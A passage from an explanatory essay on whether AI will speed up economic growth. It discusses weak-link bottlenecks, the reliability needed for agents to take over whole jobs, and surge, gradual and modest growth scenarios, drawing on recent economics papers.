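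They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving at their usual pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the existing trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the equations, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones concludes that growth can't speed up much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

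Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Some of the disagreement is about timing. In one version of the model, the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then because it predicts that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

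### Agents that do whole jobs

The tenfold limit disappears if nothing is left for people to do. An agent that could do everything an accountant does, including phoning the client about a missing receipt, would remove all the weak links in that job. It might not need to do every current task. Much office work, such as status meetings and handover notes, exists because several people share a job, and a single agent could skip it.

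Acemoglu thinks agents are better suited to helping with particular tasks than to taking over whole jobs. Digital Today reports his example of an X-ray technician, whose job consists of 30 different tasks. If an agent did each task correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the result, it would complete all 30 correctly only 74% of the time. At 99.9% per task, it would do so 97% of the time. So taking over a whole job can require an error rate about a tenth as high as helping with its parts, unless the agent catches its own mistakes. This is a reason to expect agents that take over whole jobs to arrive later, by about 13 months on the simplest horizon trend.

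Automation can also bring very large gains even if a small amount of human work remains. Waymo's remote staff work about 4% as many hours as drivers would. If the service needed no other labour, it could provide 25 times as many rides per hour worked, though people also have to clean and repair the cars.

But even an agent that does its own job reliably can be held up by other people's work. One that designs buildings in an afternoon still has to wait for planning officers and bricklayers. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish competence at individual tasks from coordination within firms, and argue that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when it reaches each threshold. Agents could pass the first years before the second. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find that even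 when AI eventually automates everything, the last part of human work disappears slowly. Their model still allows explosive growth, because machines can multiply in the meantime, but wages stagnate in the long run.

The counter-argument is therefore strong for work done entirely on a computer, but much weaker for the economy as a whole until robots can do physical work.

### Surge, gradual rise or little

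Greater reliability adds little if AI remains limited to the fifth of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation. In that case the gain over ten years is between 0.66% and about 7%, depending mainly on whether firms can stop checking AI's work. Greater reliability would also add little for a while if most of the remaining tasks need 99.9% reliability, like those at the payroll company, but the small early gains would not help predict later ones.

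A gradual rise is more likely if reliable agents take over most cognitive work one task at a time, while people remain essential to physical work and final decisions. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, about twice the long-run American rate.

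A surge requires AI to take over much of the economy's work quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Jones also co-wrote the paper on weak links, so someone can believe in bottlenecks and still consider a surge possible.

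Such a surge might not last. The 18% gain from automating all cognitive work would add less than one percentage point to annual growth if it arrived over 20 years. If it arrived in two, it would add more than eight points a year, but only for those two years. To keep growth that high, AI would have to keep removing weak links, including those in laboratories, factories and building sites. That would require robots, power stations and permission to use them, as well as reliability.
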